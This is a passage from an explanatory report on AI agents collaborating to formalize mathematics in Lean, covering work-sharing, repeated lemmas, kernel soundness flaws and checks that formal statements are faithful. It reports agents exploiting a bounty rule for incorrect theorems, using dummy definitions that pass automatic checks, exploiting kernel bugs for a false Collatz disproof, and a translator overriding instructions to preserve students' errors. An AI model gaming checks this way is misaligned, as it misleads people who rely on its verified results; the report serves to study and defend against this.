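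Under the old rules, the system worked on the Erdős–Graham paper for about 12 days and proved none of the four target theorems. The current version proved all four in about three days. But Zhang and colleagues had also given the Refiner access to the original paper, which it lacked in the failed run. Without the paper, it had responded to blocked lemmas by inventing mathematics that was not in the paper. Only 14 of the 137 problem reports in the failed run cited the length limit, so the Refiner's lack of access to the paper was probably the larger cause of the failure.

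A time limit, such as the bounty market's 24-hour reservations, is a simpler way to free a task. It keeps an inactive agent from blocking others indefinitely, but it can interrupt an agent that is close to finishing. Counting failed attempts has a similar weakness, because it can end work on a task that would eventually succeed. In LeanMarathon's longest run, the Refiner had to reopen one lemma in ten rounds. It had moved more and more of the argument into that lemma, and in round 25 it divided the material again to follow the paper's order. The agents eventually proved the lemma.

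A better guide is whether the agents are learning anything new from their failures. On problem 1196, the Refiner added a deeper missing lemma in each of five successive rounds. The original claim stayed open, but each round reduced it to something more basic, until the Workers reached lemmas they could prove. They then worked back up to the original claim and proved it seven rounds after first reporting it.

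LeanMarathon made no such progress when Zhang and colleagues gave it OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, another of Erdős's questions. The proof relies on advanced number theory that is almost entirely missing from Mathlib. The agents replaced this theory with dummy definitions, which passed the automatic checks, but the later steps needed the real objects. The program returned to the same lemma round after round. Assigning more Workers to the lemma would not have helped, because someone first had to formalize the missing theory.

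## Duplicated work and the reuse of results

Having agents claim tasks from a list keeps two of them from taking the same one, but a large group can still duplicate work. Two agents may prove the same lemma under different names or state the same idea in incompatible ways. One agent may also spend hours on an approach that another has already tried without success.

Proving a lemma twice wastes the work of one proof. Usually nothing more is lost, because later proofs can use either copy. Retrying a failed approach also wastes a limited amount of work, but this happens again with every agent that tries it.

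Incompatible statements usually waste more work than duplication does, because the loss grows as agents build on them. If two agents describe the corners of Huang's cube differently and each proves fifty lemmas, the group can't combine the two sets until someone proves the descriptions equivalent. If the definitions disagree even in one boundary case, they aren't equivalent, and the group has to redo some of the lemmas.

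Agents don't reliably arrive at the same intermediate statements. *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark for proving Rust programs correct, removes lemmas from finished projects and has agents rebuild the proofs. Over 200 tasks, the agents restated only 11% of the removed lemmas. Their other lemmas may still be compatible with the originals, since a theorem can have many proofs, but groups working separately on one theorem can't count on their pieces matching.

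A definition can also be too narrow for the next person who needs it. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes an expert's review of a formalization written mostly by an agent. The definitions were the weakest part of the formalization. For example, the agent defined finitely generated subsheaves, a construction from geometry, only for sheaves of abelian groups. Anyone who later needs the construction for sheaves of rings will have to write another definition and transfer the existing lemmas to it. The agents on Meta's textbook project had to do similar work. Gloeckle and colleagues mention an issue for transferring proofs about one function to a finer-grained version of it.

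### Repeated lemmas in the Fermat proof

The August 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains a great deal of repetition. About two weeks after the run, Claude gave Anthropic these figures:

- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file.
- About a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of definitions or lemmas found elsewhere in the proof.
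- One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

If two in five of the proof's 533,000 helper lemmas are repeats, agents wrote more than 200,000 repeated statements. The figures come from Claude's own assessment, and Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude counted, but others can check them because the code is public. A word-for-word comparison misses repeated lemmas that agents phrased differently, so the true share of repeated mathematics is probably higher. But some agents may have copied a lemma together with its proof, which takes much less work than proving it again.

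Claude attributed the repetition to agents proving each card in isolation. A proof on Prove2Me can import other cards, but not the helper lemmas inside their proof files. Agents wrote about 18 such lemmas for every theorem in the final proof.

Suppose nobody had made a card for the neighbours claim in Euclid's proof. An agent proving the size claim would have to show, inside its own file, that no number larger than 1 divides both N! and N! + 1. Another agent might be proving that for N of at least 3, every prime factor of N! − 1 is larger than N. It would need the same kind of fact about N! − 1 and N!, and would write its own lemma. Each agent's choice is reasonable, because a short helper lemma takes less effort than a new card with a description. But over roughly 30,000 cards, these choices produce many lemmas that prove nearly the same thing.

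Since Lean checked every copy, the repetition doesn't make the theorem less certain. It mostly creates extra work later, for example when someone wants to improve a lemma that appears in 300 files. On the last evening of the run, an agent estimated that putting the whole proof into a single Lean environment would take about a week of removing duplicates. The team built it as one project two days later, but much of the repetition remained.

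Exact copies explain only part of the difference in length between the two Fermat proofs. Without its boilerplate and copied lines, the August proof would still have about eight million lines, roughly four times as many as the November proof.

Agents may repeat themselves even when no platform isolates their files. *SeVerus* found that agents' proofs generally contained more duplicated blocks of code than human-written ones. In one project, TLA-RS, there was no such difference, but coding agents had reportedly written the original code as well.

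### Searching before proving

Prove2Me's search tool searches the ordinary-language descriptions of its cards. According to Chen and colleagues, agents are instructed to search before they post a statement and to write a new one only if nothing suitable exists. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* credits the descriptions with making reuse possible and leading to a simpler proof, although Anthropic did not report a run on the platform without them.

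Search can't find a statement that nobody has posted yet. If two agents search for the same unposted lemma at the same time, both find nothing and may start proving it, unless one posts the statement and claims it first. Searching the cards also misses helper lemmas inside proof files, because they have no descriptions of their own.

The results an agent needs may also look different from the statement it is trying to prove. On the tenth day of the August run, one of Anthropic's agents was treating a statement about the coefficients of certain series as a fairly large task. A reviewing agent suggested that the statement followed in a few lines from two lemmas already proved and a construction finished that afternoon. The first agent would have had to know which lemmas to look for to find this proof by searching. Chen and colleagues call searching a large and growing collection an open research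 question.

Links between results can help agents find work they can reuse. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents post messages that cite earlier ones, and each message lists the later messages that refer to it. On one algebra problem, an agent posted a one-sentence plan, and another turned it into a lemma with a checked proof. Agents who read the plan could follow a link to the lemma without guessing its wording.

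How an agent states a lemma also affects whether others can use it. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) includes instructions for a lemma-planning agent to check a shared pool first, generalise an existing lemma instead of adding one that is nearly the same, and avoid tailoring a lemma to a single goal. In the Euclid example, both agents could use one general lemma: for every m, no number larger than 1 divides both m and m + 1. But a general lemma can be harder to prove, and the extra effort is wasted if no other agent needs it.

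### Agreeing on one statement

Search helps agents find existing statements, but not choose between several versions of one. To address this, the captain of a Prove2Me project (the person who starts it) lists the main lemmas in order as milestones, usually in the wording of the source paper or textbook. The captain links each milestone to one card as its official Lean version. Agents then prove that card or import it, instead of writing their own version. The project on the Sensitivity Conjecture had four milestones, including interlacing and the spectrum lemma.

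In the November Fermat run, the 59 intermediate statements that Anthropic supplied had a similar function. A thousand agents could work on different parts of the proof because they knew in advance exactly which results the other parts would provide.

Milestones cover only the lemmas that someone has thought to list. Listing them is easiest with a published proof, where the captain can take them from the text. A group looking for a new proof may not know its main lemmas until late in the work. Even with a known proof, agents write most of the smaller statements themselves and can choose incompatible versions. If the official version of a milestone is wrong, every proof that imports it depends on the wrong statement.

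Prove2Me gives contributors credit for proving an open theorem, and also for proposing a statement that other proofs later import. The credit for reuse gives agents a reason to publish a useful helper lemma as a card, where others can find it. Chen and colleagues don't measure how much this credit changes what agents do. It could also encourage agents to post many obvious statements in the hope that someone will import them, which would make searching harder.

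### Recording dead ends

Failed approaches matter more when nobody knows the answer in advance. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., 2026) describes how teams of agents at Google searched for quantum computer programs that use fewer resources. Each solution included a Lean proof that the program was correct and that its resource use stayed below a stated bound. The teams organised their agents in various ways and shared results through a wiki and regular conferences.

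The wiki's directory for each problem contains the best solution so far, Lean files that other teams can import, and notes that classify ideas as verified, promising or dead ends. A separate program checks the Lean files before they enter the wiki, but it can't check the notes, so a dead-end note should give a concrete obstruction, such as a numerical counterexample or a lemma showing why the idea fails. One note proving that a shortcut could not work stopped two proposals from other teams.

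A new solution normally has to reduce the cost by at least 5% before it replaces the old one in the wiki, so that teams don't have to keep adapting their work to small changes. But two teams could each find the same 3% improvement without learning of it from the wiki.

Every four hours, the teams met on a shared forum to ask questions, criticise claims and propose unproved ideas. The rules encouraged direct replies because agents on an unstructured board tend to post status reports without responding to each other. In a simulation of a light-sensitive molecule, the largest single improvement, a 34% cut in the computing resources needed, began as one team's proposal at one of these meetings, which another team then refined and proved.

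For each improvement made after both the wiki and the conferences were in use, Shirobokov and colleagues classified the origin of the new idea. Averaged over three scientific problems, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. The share from other teams ranged from 13% on one problem to 63% on another. These figures are rough because one proof often combines ideas from several sources. They also count only improvements, so they omit the work that dead-end notes saved. There was no comparison run in which the teams shared nothing, so it is hard to say how much they would have achieved separately.

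A note that wrongly calls a task a dead end can do more harm than no note. In *SeVerus*, the agent Luna gave up on 17 tasks that it judged impossible, but solved six of them in another attempt. The agent Sol judged three tasks impossible, and another attempt solved all three. If the agents had recorded these judgments and later agents had trusted them, the group would have left nine solvable tasks unsolved. This is a good reason to require dead-end notes to include an obstruction that others can check, and to treat "I tried this and failed" as much weaker evidence.

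### When repeating work pays

Those nine tasks also show that a second attempt at the same problem can be worthwhile. An agent's attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and an early choice can lead to a different proof. Some attempts also end for no clear reason. Luna stopped voluntarily 101 times, and in 44 of those cases it stopped in the middle of a plan, just after rerunning its checks, and gave no explanation.

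Suppose each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − q)ᵏ
```

For a lemma that an agent proves one time in five, q is 0.2:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
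| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

The group needs only one success, and Lean can check for it, so nobody has to compare 16 proofs by hand. Deliberate repetition makes most sense for a lemma that is delaying many others. It is wasteful when time doesn't matter, because an agent that made the attempts one after another and stopped at the first success would need only about five on average.

The formula is too optimistic for copies of one model, because their attempts are not independent. The copies learned from the same data and usually have the same instructions, so they tend to lack the same facts and try the same idea first. Suppose a model has a 40% chance per attempt of proving each lemma in one half of a project, but never proves those in the other half because it lacks an idea they require. Its average success rate is 20%, and for 16 attempts at each lemma the formula gives 97% of the lemmas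 proved. The model would actually prove about 50%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

Kung and colleagues' test of Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this pattern. The model attempted each of the 30 advanced problems 128 times and solved only one problem. If it had had even a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt, the formula predicts that it would have solved about 28. Its chance must have been far smaller for most of these problems.

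*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* describes eight agents running Claude-5-Sonnet that all started on the same route to a proof. They had to prove that polynomials with rational coefficients and an integer constant term don't have unique factorization. One reason is that X = 2 · (X/2) = 2 · 2 · (X/4), and so on, so the factoring never ends.

The eight agents could read each other's messages, so they divided the route between them. One posted the argument that factoring has to end wherever factorization is unique, and warned that a common tactic would not prove a certain identity by itself. Another proved a lemma about the constant terms, and a third checked a proof sketch with three open lemmas. A fourth read their messages before running Lean, and its full proof passed on the third check. All eight submitted correct proofs, while a single agent and a group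 of four failed. Eight agents also have more chances to succeed than four, so this example can't show how much of the success came from sharing.

Sharing is also likely to make agents even more alike, because they read the same messages. A group can preserve some variety by using different models, giving agents different plans, or keeping some of them away from the shared notes for a while. The quantum teams worked separately between conferences and had different prompts and divisions of labour, although all the large runs used Gemini 4 Carbon models.

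## Checking proofs by machine

A group can use strong and weak models side by side because it doesn't have to judge a Lean proof by who wrote it. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms and definitions the proof uses, even if the agent that wrote it is usually unreliable.

On the last evening of the August 2026 Fermat run, one of Anthropic's agents rechecked its argument after another agent objected, and found that it had approved a false lemma. The argument had cancelled a multiplication where this isn't allowed. On a clock, for example, doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock, so two hours with the same double can be different. Without the objection, agents might have wasted a lot of time on the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

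An agent can get Lean to accept a worthless file by adding an axiom or proving an easier statement. Lea, a system for mathematicians who direct agents, therefore has two labels for finished proofs. Patel and colleagues call a proof "formalized" if its file compiles without `sorry`. They call it "verified" only after a separate tool has rechecked it with the kernel, compared the statement with the intended one, and checked the axioms against a list.

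### When separate proofs add up

Suppose agents have proved every claim in a dependency graph, each in its own file and each assuming the claims it uses. Together, the files prove the theorem if these conditions hold:

- Every proved statement is exactly the one that other proofs assume.
- No proof uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, apart from the claims it openly depends on.
- No proof contains a placeholder.
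- The graph has no loop.

Even a small mismatch between statements can leave a gap. In Euclid's proof, the size claim assumes that N! is divisible by every whole number from 1 to N. If another agent proves this only for numbers smaller than N, both files compile, but together they do not rule out N itself as a prime factor of N! + 1. Two statements can also look identical but differ in meaning, because their files define a term differently or use different versions of Mathlib. Chen and colleagues avoid the version problem on Prove2Me by keeping the environments for different versions separate.

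Circular dependencies between proofs can make false claims appear proved. Let claim A be 1 = 2 and claim B be 2 = 3. One agent proves B from A by adding 1 to both sides, and another proves A from B by subtracting 1. Each proof is valid given its assumption, the statements match, and neither agent has added an axiom or left a gap. Neither claim has been proved, but this is visible only in the dependency graph, where arrows run both ways between A and B.

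In a graph without loops, one can list the claims so that each comes after all the claims it uses. The first claim then has a proof from the axioms alone, and each later claim, up to the theorem, uses only claims already proved. Claims A and B can't both appear on such a list, because each would have to come after the other. A group therefore only needs to check each file separately and then check the graph for loops, and no agent has to take in the whole proof.

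### Rechecking the Fermat proof

Prove2Me had checked the cards for Fermat's Last Theorem only one at a time. About 25 minutes after the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent posted an update telling the project's readers that the accurate description for now was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform, without relying on the platform's own records. According to the update, the recheck had to confirm that each proof matched its card and used only the standard axioms and the card's declared imports, that the graph had no loops, and that every branch ended in a complete proof. These checks covered the conditions for joining separate proofs.

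A day later, the team built the whole proof as a single Lean project. Prove2Me treats imported theorems as assumptions when it checks a card, but the single project includes their proofs, so Lean can trace the dependencies down to the axioms. The build fails if it finds a `sorry` or if the axioms behind the final theorem are not exactly the three standard ones. The project also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the team's version.

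A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Anyone can download the files, but few people could repeat the build on their own computers.

Anthropic then ran two outside tools on the released files. One was comparator, from the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. The user names a challenge file, a solution file, the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit, according to comparator's page on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages. The challenge file for Fermat's Last Theorem imports only Mathlib. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in that file and had used only the permitted axioms.

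Comparator also replayed the entire proof by exporting the finished proof and running it through Lean's kernel from scratch. Lean files can contain programs, such as tactics, that run during compilation, and a malicious one could interfere with Lean while it checks the file. A replay checks the exported proof in a process that does not run those programs.

Comparator also reduces what a person has to read. Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, which checks a disproof of one form of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, tells readers to inspect only the challenge file. That file defines how to count unit distances and states the theorem. Readers still have to decide whether it states the intended theorem.

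The other tool was nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust. Anthropic ran it with small published changes that made it faster without altering its rules, and nanoda accepted every definition and theorem. So an error in the official kernel could have let a false step into the proof only if nanoda had also accepted that step.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

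Less than a month earlier, both kernels had accepted a false proof concerning the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. However, it exploited errors in the two programs and did not show whether the conjecture is true.

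De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) traces the failure to how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its elements. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions are nested, such as one that defines a tree as a label and a list of smaller trees. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily converts nested definitions into a simpler form. The conversion sometimes dropped part of a definition before the kernel had checked that part, and Kumar's file had an invalid expression there.

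Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the error, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects such definitions. The file bypassed that stage with a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the flaw as a mistake in the implementation, not in the theory behind Lean.

Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated error, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was gone from the latest version. The older version accepted the invalid expression in Kumar's file. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested that both errors were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

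Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the flaw also worked against comparator, and recommends updating nanoda as well as Lean. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw because its code for these definitions was ported from the official kernel.

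*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Kumar used the false proof to publicise his company, but that Claude and anyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was cheating. The post also predicts that within a year an incorrect proof of this kind will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

### A string function and other flaws

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits described a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked with blue check marks. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to a function that extracts part of a piece of text. For certain extreme inputs, Lean's logical definition of the function and the compiled code gave different answers. Using both answers, one could prove a contradiction, and from that anything else.

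The flaw was outside the kernel. The false proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an additional axiom. `#print axioms` therefore listed a fourth axiom beside the standard three, which would have made the build of Anthropic's Fermat proof fail. The flaw affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report, and the disagreement between the two answers five days after. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0, starting with its first release candidate.

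The same release fixed three flaws that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models, two in the kernel and one in the part of Lean that manages memory (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). The table includes these and an earlier flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

| Flaw | Fixed in | What can stop a false proof that uses it |
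|---|---|---|
| A malicious program running inside Lean could mislead the kernel | 4.32.1, 22 July | Comparator |
| The kernel skipped part of a nested definition (the Collatz case) | 4.32.2, 28 July | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Compiled code disagreed with the definition of a text function | 4.34.0, 14 September | Checking the axioms |
| The result of comparing two expressions could depend on earlier comparisons | 4.34.0, 14 September | Nanoda |
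| The kernel did not reject certain unclear expressions | 4.34.0, 14 September | Probably lean4lean, but nanoda had the same flaw |
| A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow | 4.34.0, 14 September | A kernel that doesn't run on Lean's own runtime |

The table is incomplete. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 corrections and safeguards from the weeks around the Collatz case. Five fixed definite soundness flaws, which are errors that could let Lean accept a false theorem. Two of those five flaws could also affect people using comparator.

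The three flaws from OpenAI are a small concern for the Fermat proof because they require specially constructed input, which an agent is very unlikely to produce by accident. However, the proof's upgrade to Lean 4.33 came too early to include the September fixes, and nanoda shared one of the flaws, so the two kernels' agreement doesn't strictly rule out an error from that flaw.

A group that rewards agents for accepted proofs has more reason to worry about kernel flaws. Agents have already exploited a rule in LeanMarathon and collected bounties for incorrect theorems, though neither case involved a kernel flaw. Starting from one of the reported flaws, an OpenAI agent produced two ways to exploit it, so at least some models can construct proofs that exploit such flaws when asked.

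### Replay, second kernels and smaller cores

Replay protects against programs that interfere with Lean during compilation, but not against errors in the kernel itself. In Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a test case for comparing kernels, the official kernel derives a faulty rule from a definition, then derives the same rule again when it replays the exported file.

A second kernel can catch such an error if its developer wrote the relevant part separately. Lean4lean offered no protection in the Collatz case because it followed the official kernel too closely there. However, it probably did not have a September flaw that nanoda shared with the official kernel. Running all three kernels would therefore give better protection than running any two.

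Even a kernel written from scratch protects less against deliberate attacks than against accidents. Two unrelated errors rarely affect the same honest proof, but someone who knows about both can write a proof that exploits both, and the Lean Language Reference warns that this is possible with the Collatz flaw. A group that accepts proofs from unknown agents therefore has to keep every checker up to date.

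Developers can also make the trusted program smaller. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* uses the Collatz case to question how much a kernel should contain, while acknowledging that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness flaws too. Lean's kernel supports nested definitions directly. If another program converted them first and the kernel checked the full result, a mistake in the conversion would matter less, though the conversion would still have to preserve what the author meant.

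Kumar's company takes another approach with Candle, a checker that has itself been formally proved correct. This should prevent many programming mistakes, though people still have to trust the specification used in that proof and the computer that runs the checker.

Lean's developers have mainly added more checks. Since version 4.34.0, the kernel has checked the rules it generates from a definition. It also limits the size of the numbers it computes. Lean requires a recent version of an outside arithmetic library because older versions had errors that could lead to unsound results. These safeguards can protect against some undiscovered flaws, but they also add code that people have to trust.

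### When a new version breaks old proofs

Updating Lean can break proofs that worked in the old version, which is why nearly a fifth of the files in Anthropic's Fermat proof needed individual repairs after the move to Lean 4.33. A Lean file usually contains instructions for finding a proof, and a tactic may carry them out differently after an update, even though the theorem is still true. Anthropic doesn't divide the repairs by cause, but one likely cause is that version 4.33 made Lean stricter about which definitions it expands when it tries to apply a lemma. As a result, an automatic tactic can fail to use a lemma that it used before. Users can restore the old behaviour and repair the affected proofs gradually.

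The agents had tried to protect their files from such changes. Nearly a third of the proof's bytes are generated openings that switch off parts of Lean's automation so that each proof runs in a stable environment. But about 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may use, some at 2,000 times the default and some with no limit at all. Mathlib has only five such settings. A proof that needs this much computation is more likely to fail or become very slow when a tactic changes.

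A project can avoid the repairs by staying on its old version of Lean, but it misses later fixes to the kernel unless Lean's developers release them for that version too. The project also becomes harder to combine with newer work. On Prove2Me, a proof can't import a theorem from a different version's environment, so someone has to move the theorem and its proof to the new version before agents there can use it.

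## Checking that formal statements say what was meant

Comparator can confirm that agents proved exactly the statement in a challenge file, but a person still has to decide whether the statement is the intended one. A small mistake can make even a very hard claim easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number larger than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent formalizing it meant to add the harmless condition that n is at least 4, but reversed the inequality:

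```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : Even n) (h₃ : n < 4) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h₂
  omega
```

This two-line proof is valid. The only whole number between 2 and 4 is 3, which is odd, so no n meets all three hypotheses and the theorem applies to no number. A simple test for this mistake is to look for one example that satisfies every hypothesis.

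A missing condition can do the same damage, as when Euclid's theorem loses the word "prime". The mistake can also be in a definition. Suppose the project defined primes itself, and the agent turned "divisible only by 1 and itself" into "divisible by 1 and itself":

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := 1 ∣ p ∧ p ∣ p
```

Every number is prime by this definition, so writing n as 1 + (n − 1) would prove the conjecture. Someone who read only the theorem would see nothing wrong.

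### Which statements need checking

A group that wants a single theorem has to check its statement and every definition it depends on that isn't already in Mathlib. Chen and colleagues rely on this in Prove2Me, where people audit a project's goal, definitions and milestones, and agents can add any number of other lemmas that nobody audits. An unaudited lemma can't make the final theorem false, because Lean accepts a proof that uses the lemma only if the proof works with the lemma as written. If the lemma is too weak, that proof fails.

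An unfaithful lemma can still waste a lot of work. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents formalizing parts of the classification of finite simple groups. One agent put the conclusions of Theorem 12.6 of the source among its assumptions, so another agent could prove it trivially. The mistake was discovered when agents tried to use the theorem to prove result 12.16, because they would first have had to prove the conclusions they wanted from it.

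If the goal is a library or a textbook, there may be no final theorem whose proof would fail if an earlier statement were wrong. Other people will use the individual statements, so each one that the project offers them needs checking. For *M2F* (2026), a system for formalizing mathematical literature, people checked every theorem and lemma that agents had to prove in the test textbooks against the original text and found nothing to correct. Gloeckle and colleagues' textbook project ended with about 5,900 definitions and theorems in Lean, and they limited their targets to 340 partly to reduce reviewing.

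### How often translations are wrong

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 43% of proved statements are faithful. The estimate comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which studied when a Lean proof can show that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The study used 378 short-answer problems from MATH-500, a common test set. A small model with 7 billion parameters translated the problems and candidate answers into Lean, and the system proved 314 of the resulting statements.

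An automatic check sorted these statements into groups, and one person examined 45 examples:

- About 40% were true calculations, and all six that the person checked were faithful.
- A third were true statements about something else, and none of six were faithful. For a problem with the answer 129, one said only that some number is larger than 125 and equal to 129.
- About 23% had the form X = X and were not faithful.
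- The check had labelled 2.5% as false, but the examples turned out to be correct.

Bourigault and colleagues weighted the results by the size of each group to get 43%. The estimate is rough because there were so few examples. If only 60% of the calculations were faithful, a sample of six would still be all faithful about one time in 20. The figure also describes one small model's translations of short-answer problems, so it is a poor guide to what the agents in the large projects of 2026 produce. It doesn't measure how well automatic checks detect unfaithful statements, although Chen and colleagues mention it when discussing that.

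Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent running GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 198 of them. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 67 of these as unfaithful to the original statements. A majority of three human reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were unfaithful.

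Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that carried out this review, so it was partly assessing its own translations. However, on translations by the older agent, the results of the same procedure had matched human reviewers' judgments well.

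Lean's error messages can encourage unfaithful translations, because an agent can remove an error by changing what the statement means. The messages helped the GPT-5.2 agent produce many more statements that compiled, but nearly half of the gain came from statements that the judges did not accept.

Checking the formal statements is especially important when the original argument contains a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it because the Lean statement would not compile otherwise. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. A group that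 formalizes an argument to find its errors could miss some of them in the same way.

### Reading a statement back

The captain of a Prove2Me project doesn't have to know Lean. The captain's agent drafts the statements in Lean, and a second agent translates them back into ordinary mathematics. The second agent receives the Lean code and the definitions it uses, but not the source, because with the source it might describe the intended statement instead of the one in the code. The captain compares the translation with the source and has to confirm each statement separately. A moderator then reviews the project before it opens.

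With the faulty definition of a prime, a good read-back would be "every even number larger than 2 is the sum of two numbers, each divisible by 1 and by itself". The missing "only" is much easier to notice in that sentence than in a definition in another file.

Chen and colleagues show a read-back from a project on one of Erdős's problems. For whole numbers n and M with n smaller than M, the Lean theorem says that two conditions are equivalent:

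- Some set of different numbers from n + 1 to M has the product n!.
- Some set of different numbers from n + 1 to M has the product M!/(n!)².

For example, when n = 3 and M = 6, the number 6 alone equals 3!, and the product of the remaining numbers, 4 and 5, is 20, which equals 6!/(3!)². The agent pointed out that the Lean statement doesn't require the two sets to be complementary, allows either set to be empty, and includes n = 0. The captain could then decide whether the source meant the same.

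LeanSide also translates Lean back into ordinary language, which can introduce errors too. Of the 40 unfaithful cases that the experts found, four involved a mistake in this step.

Proofs of two different answers to a problem that should have only one can expose an unfaithful statement without anyone having to check its wording. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest prime larger than 8, but the Lean version omits "smallest". Agents could then prove that both 11 and 13 are answers. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses this method, which flagged 1.8% of problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true share of unfaithful statements could be higher, because a statement can be wrong and still allow only one answer.

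In tests that included other translation models, the method flagged 225 statements. Two AI judges initially agreed that 17 of them were faithful, but both reversed all 17 verdicts when told that Lean had accepted two different answers. Reviewers can evidently notice more when they have a concrete proof to explain than when they only compare two texts.

### What AI reviewers miss

M2F counts only its human audit as a guarantee of faithfulness, because AI reviewers can share the failures of the model that wrote the statements. A second AI reviewer may also add little to the first. Across all the systems in *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Both models could have been right, or they could have missed the same errors.

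Human checks suggest that AI approval of formal statements is useful but fallible. In *Beyond Compilation*, an expert judged 67 of 70 statements that both AI models had accepted to be faithful. *FormalEvolve* (2026) compares three methods of generating formal statements. People checked 50 approved statements from each method and judged 42 or 43 of each 50 faithful. Human reviewers also disagree with each other at times. In one sample in *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases.

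*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, which is to find every defect in a statement. Four experts matched the phrases in 460 informal statements to the corresponding parts of the Lean code and marked every discrepancy. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at locating defects, found all of them in 34.3% of the defective statements and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. These figures understate how useful the model would be for rejecting faulty statements, because a reviewer needs to find only one defect to send a statement back. But if the statement has other defects and the author repairs only that one, it is still wrong and needs another review.

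Many defects depend on text elsewhere in the source. Feng and colleagues give an example from a linear algebra textbook, which explains early on that its theorems apply to both real and complex numbers. The ProofNet benchmark's Lean version of one theorem covered only complex numbers, until experts corrected it. The theorem itself doesn't mention the textbook's convention, so a reviewer who saw it alone could not have known that the Lean version was too narrow.

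Feng and colleagues also withheld such context from the models. Without it, nobody could tell whether 85 of the statements were faithful, but even the best model recognised this only 28.2% of the time. The models often gave a definite verdict anyway. A reviewer therefore needs the relevant definitions and conventions from the source as well as the theorem.

Using a different model as the reviewer can help if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the statement, but an older model can also delay good work. If an agent changes a correct statement to satisfy a mistaken reviewer, the review makes the project worse.

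### FormaTheoria: review before proof

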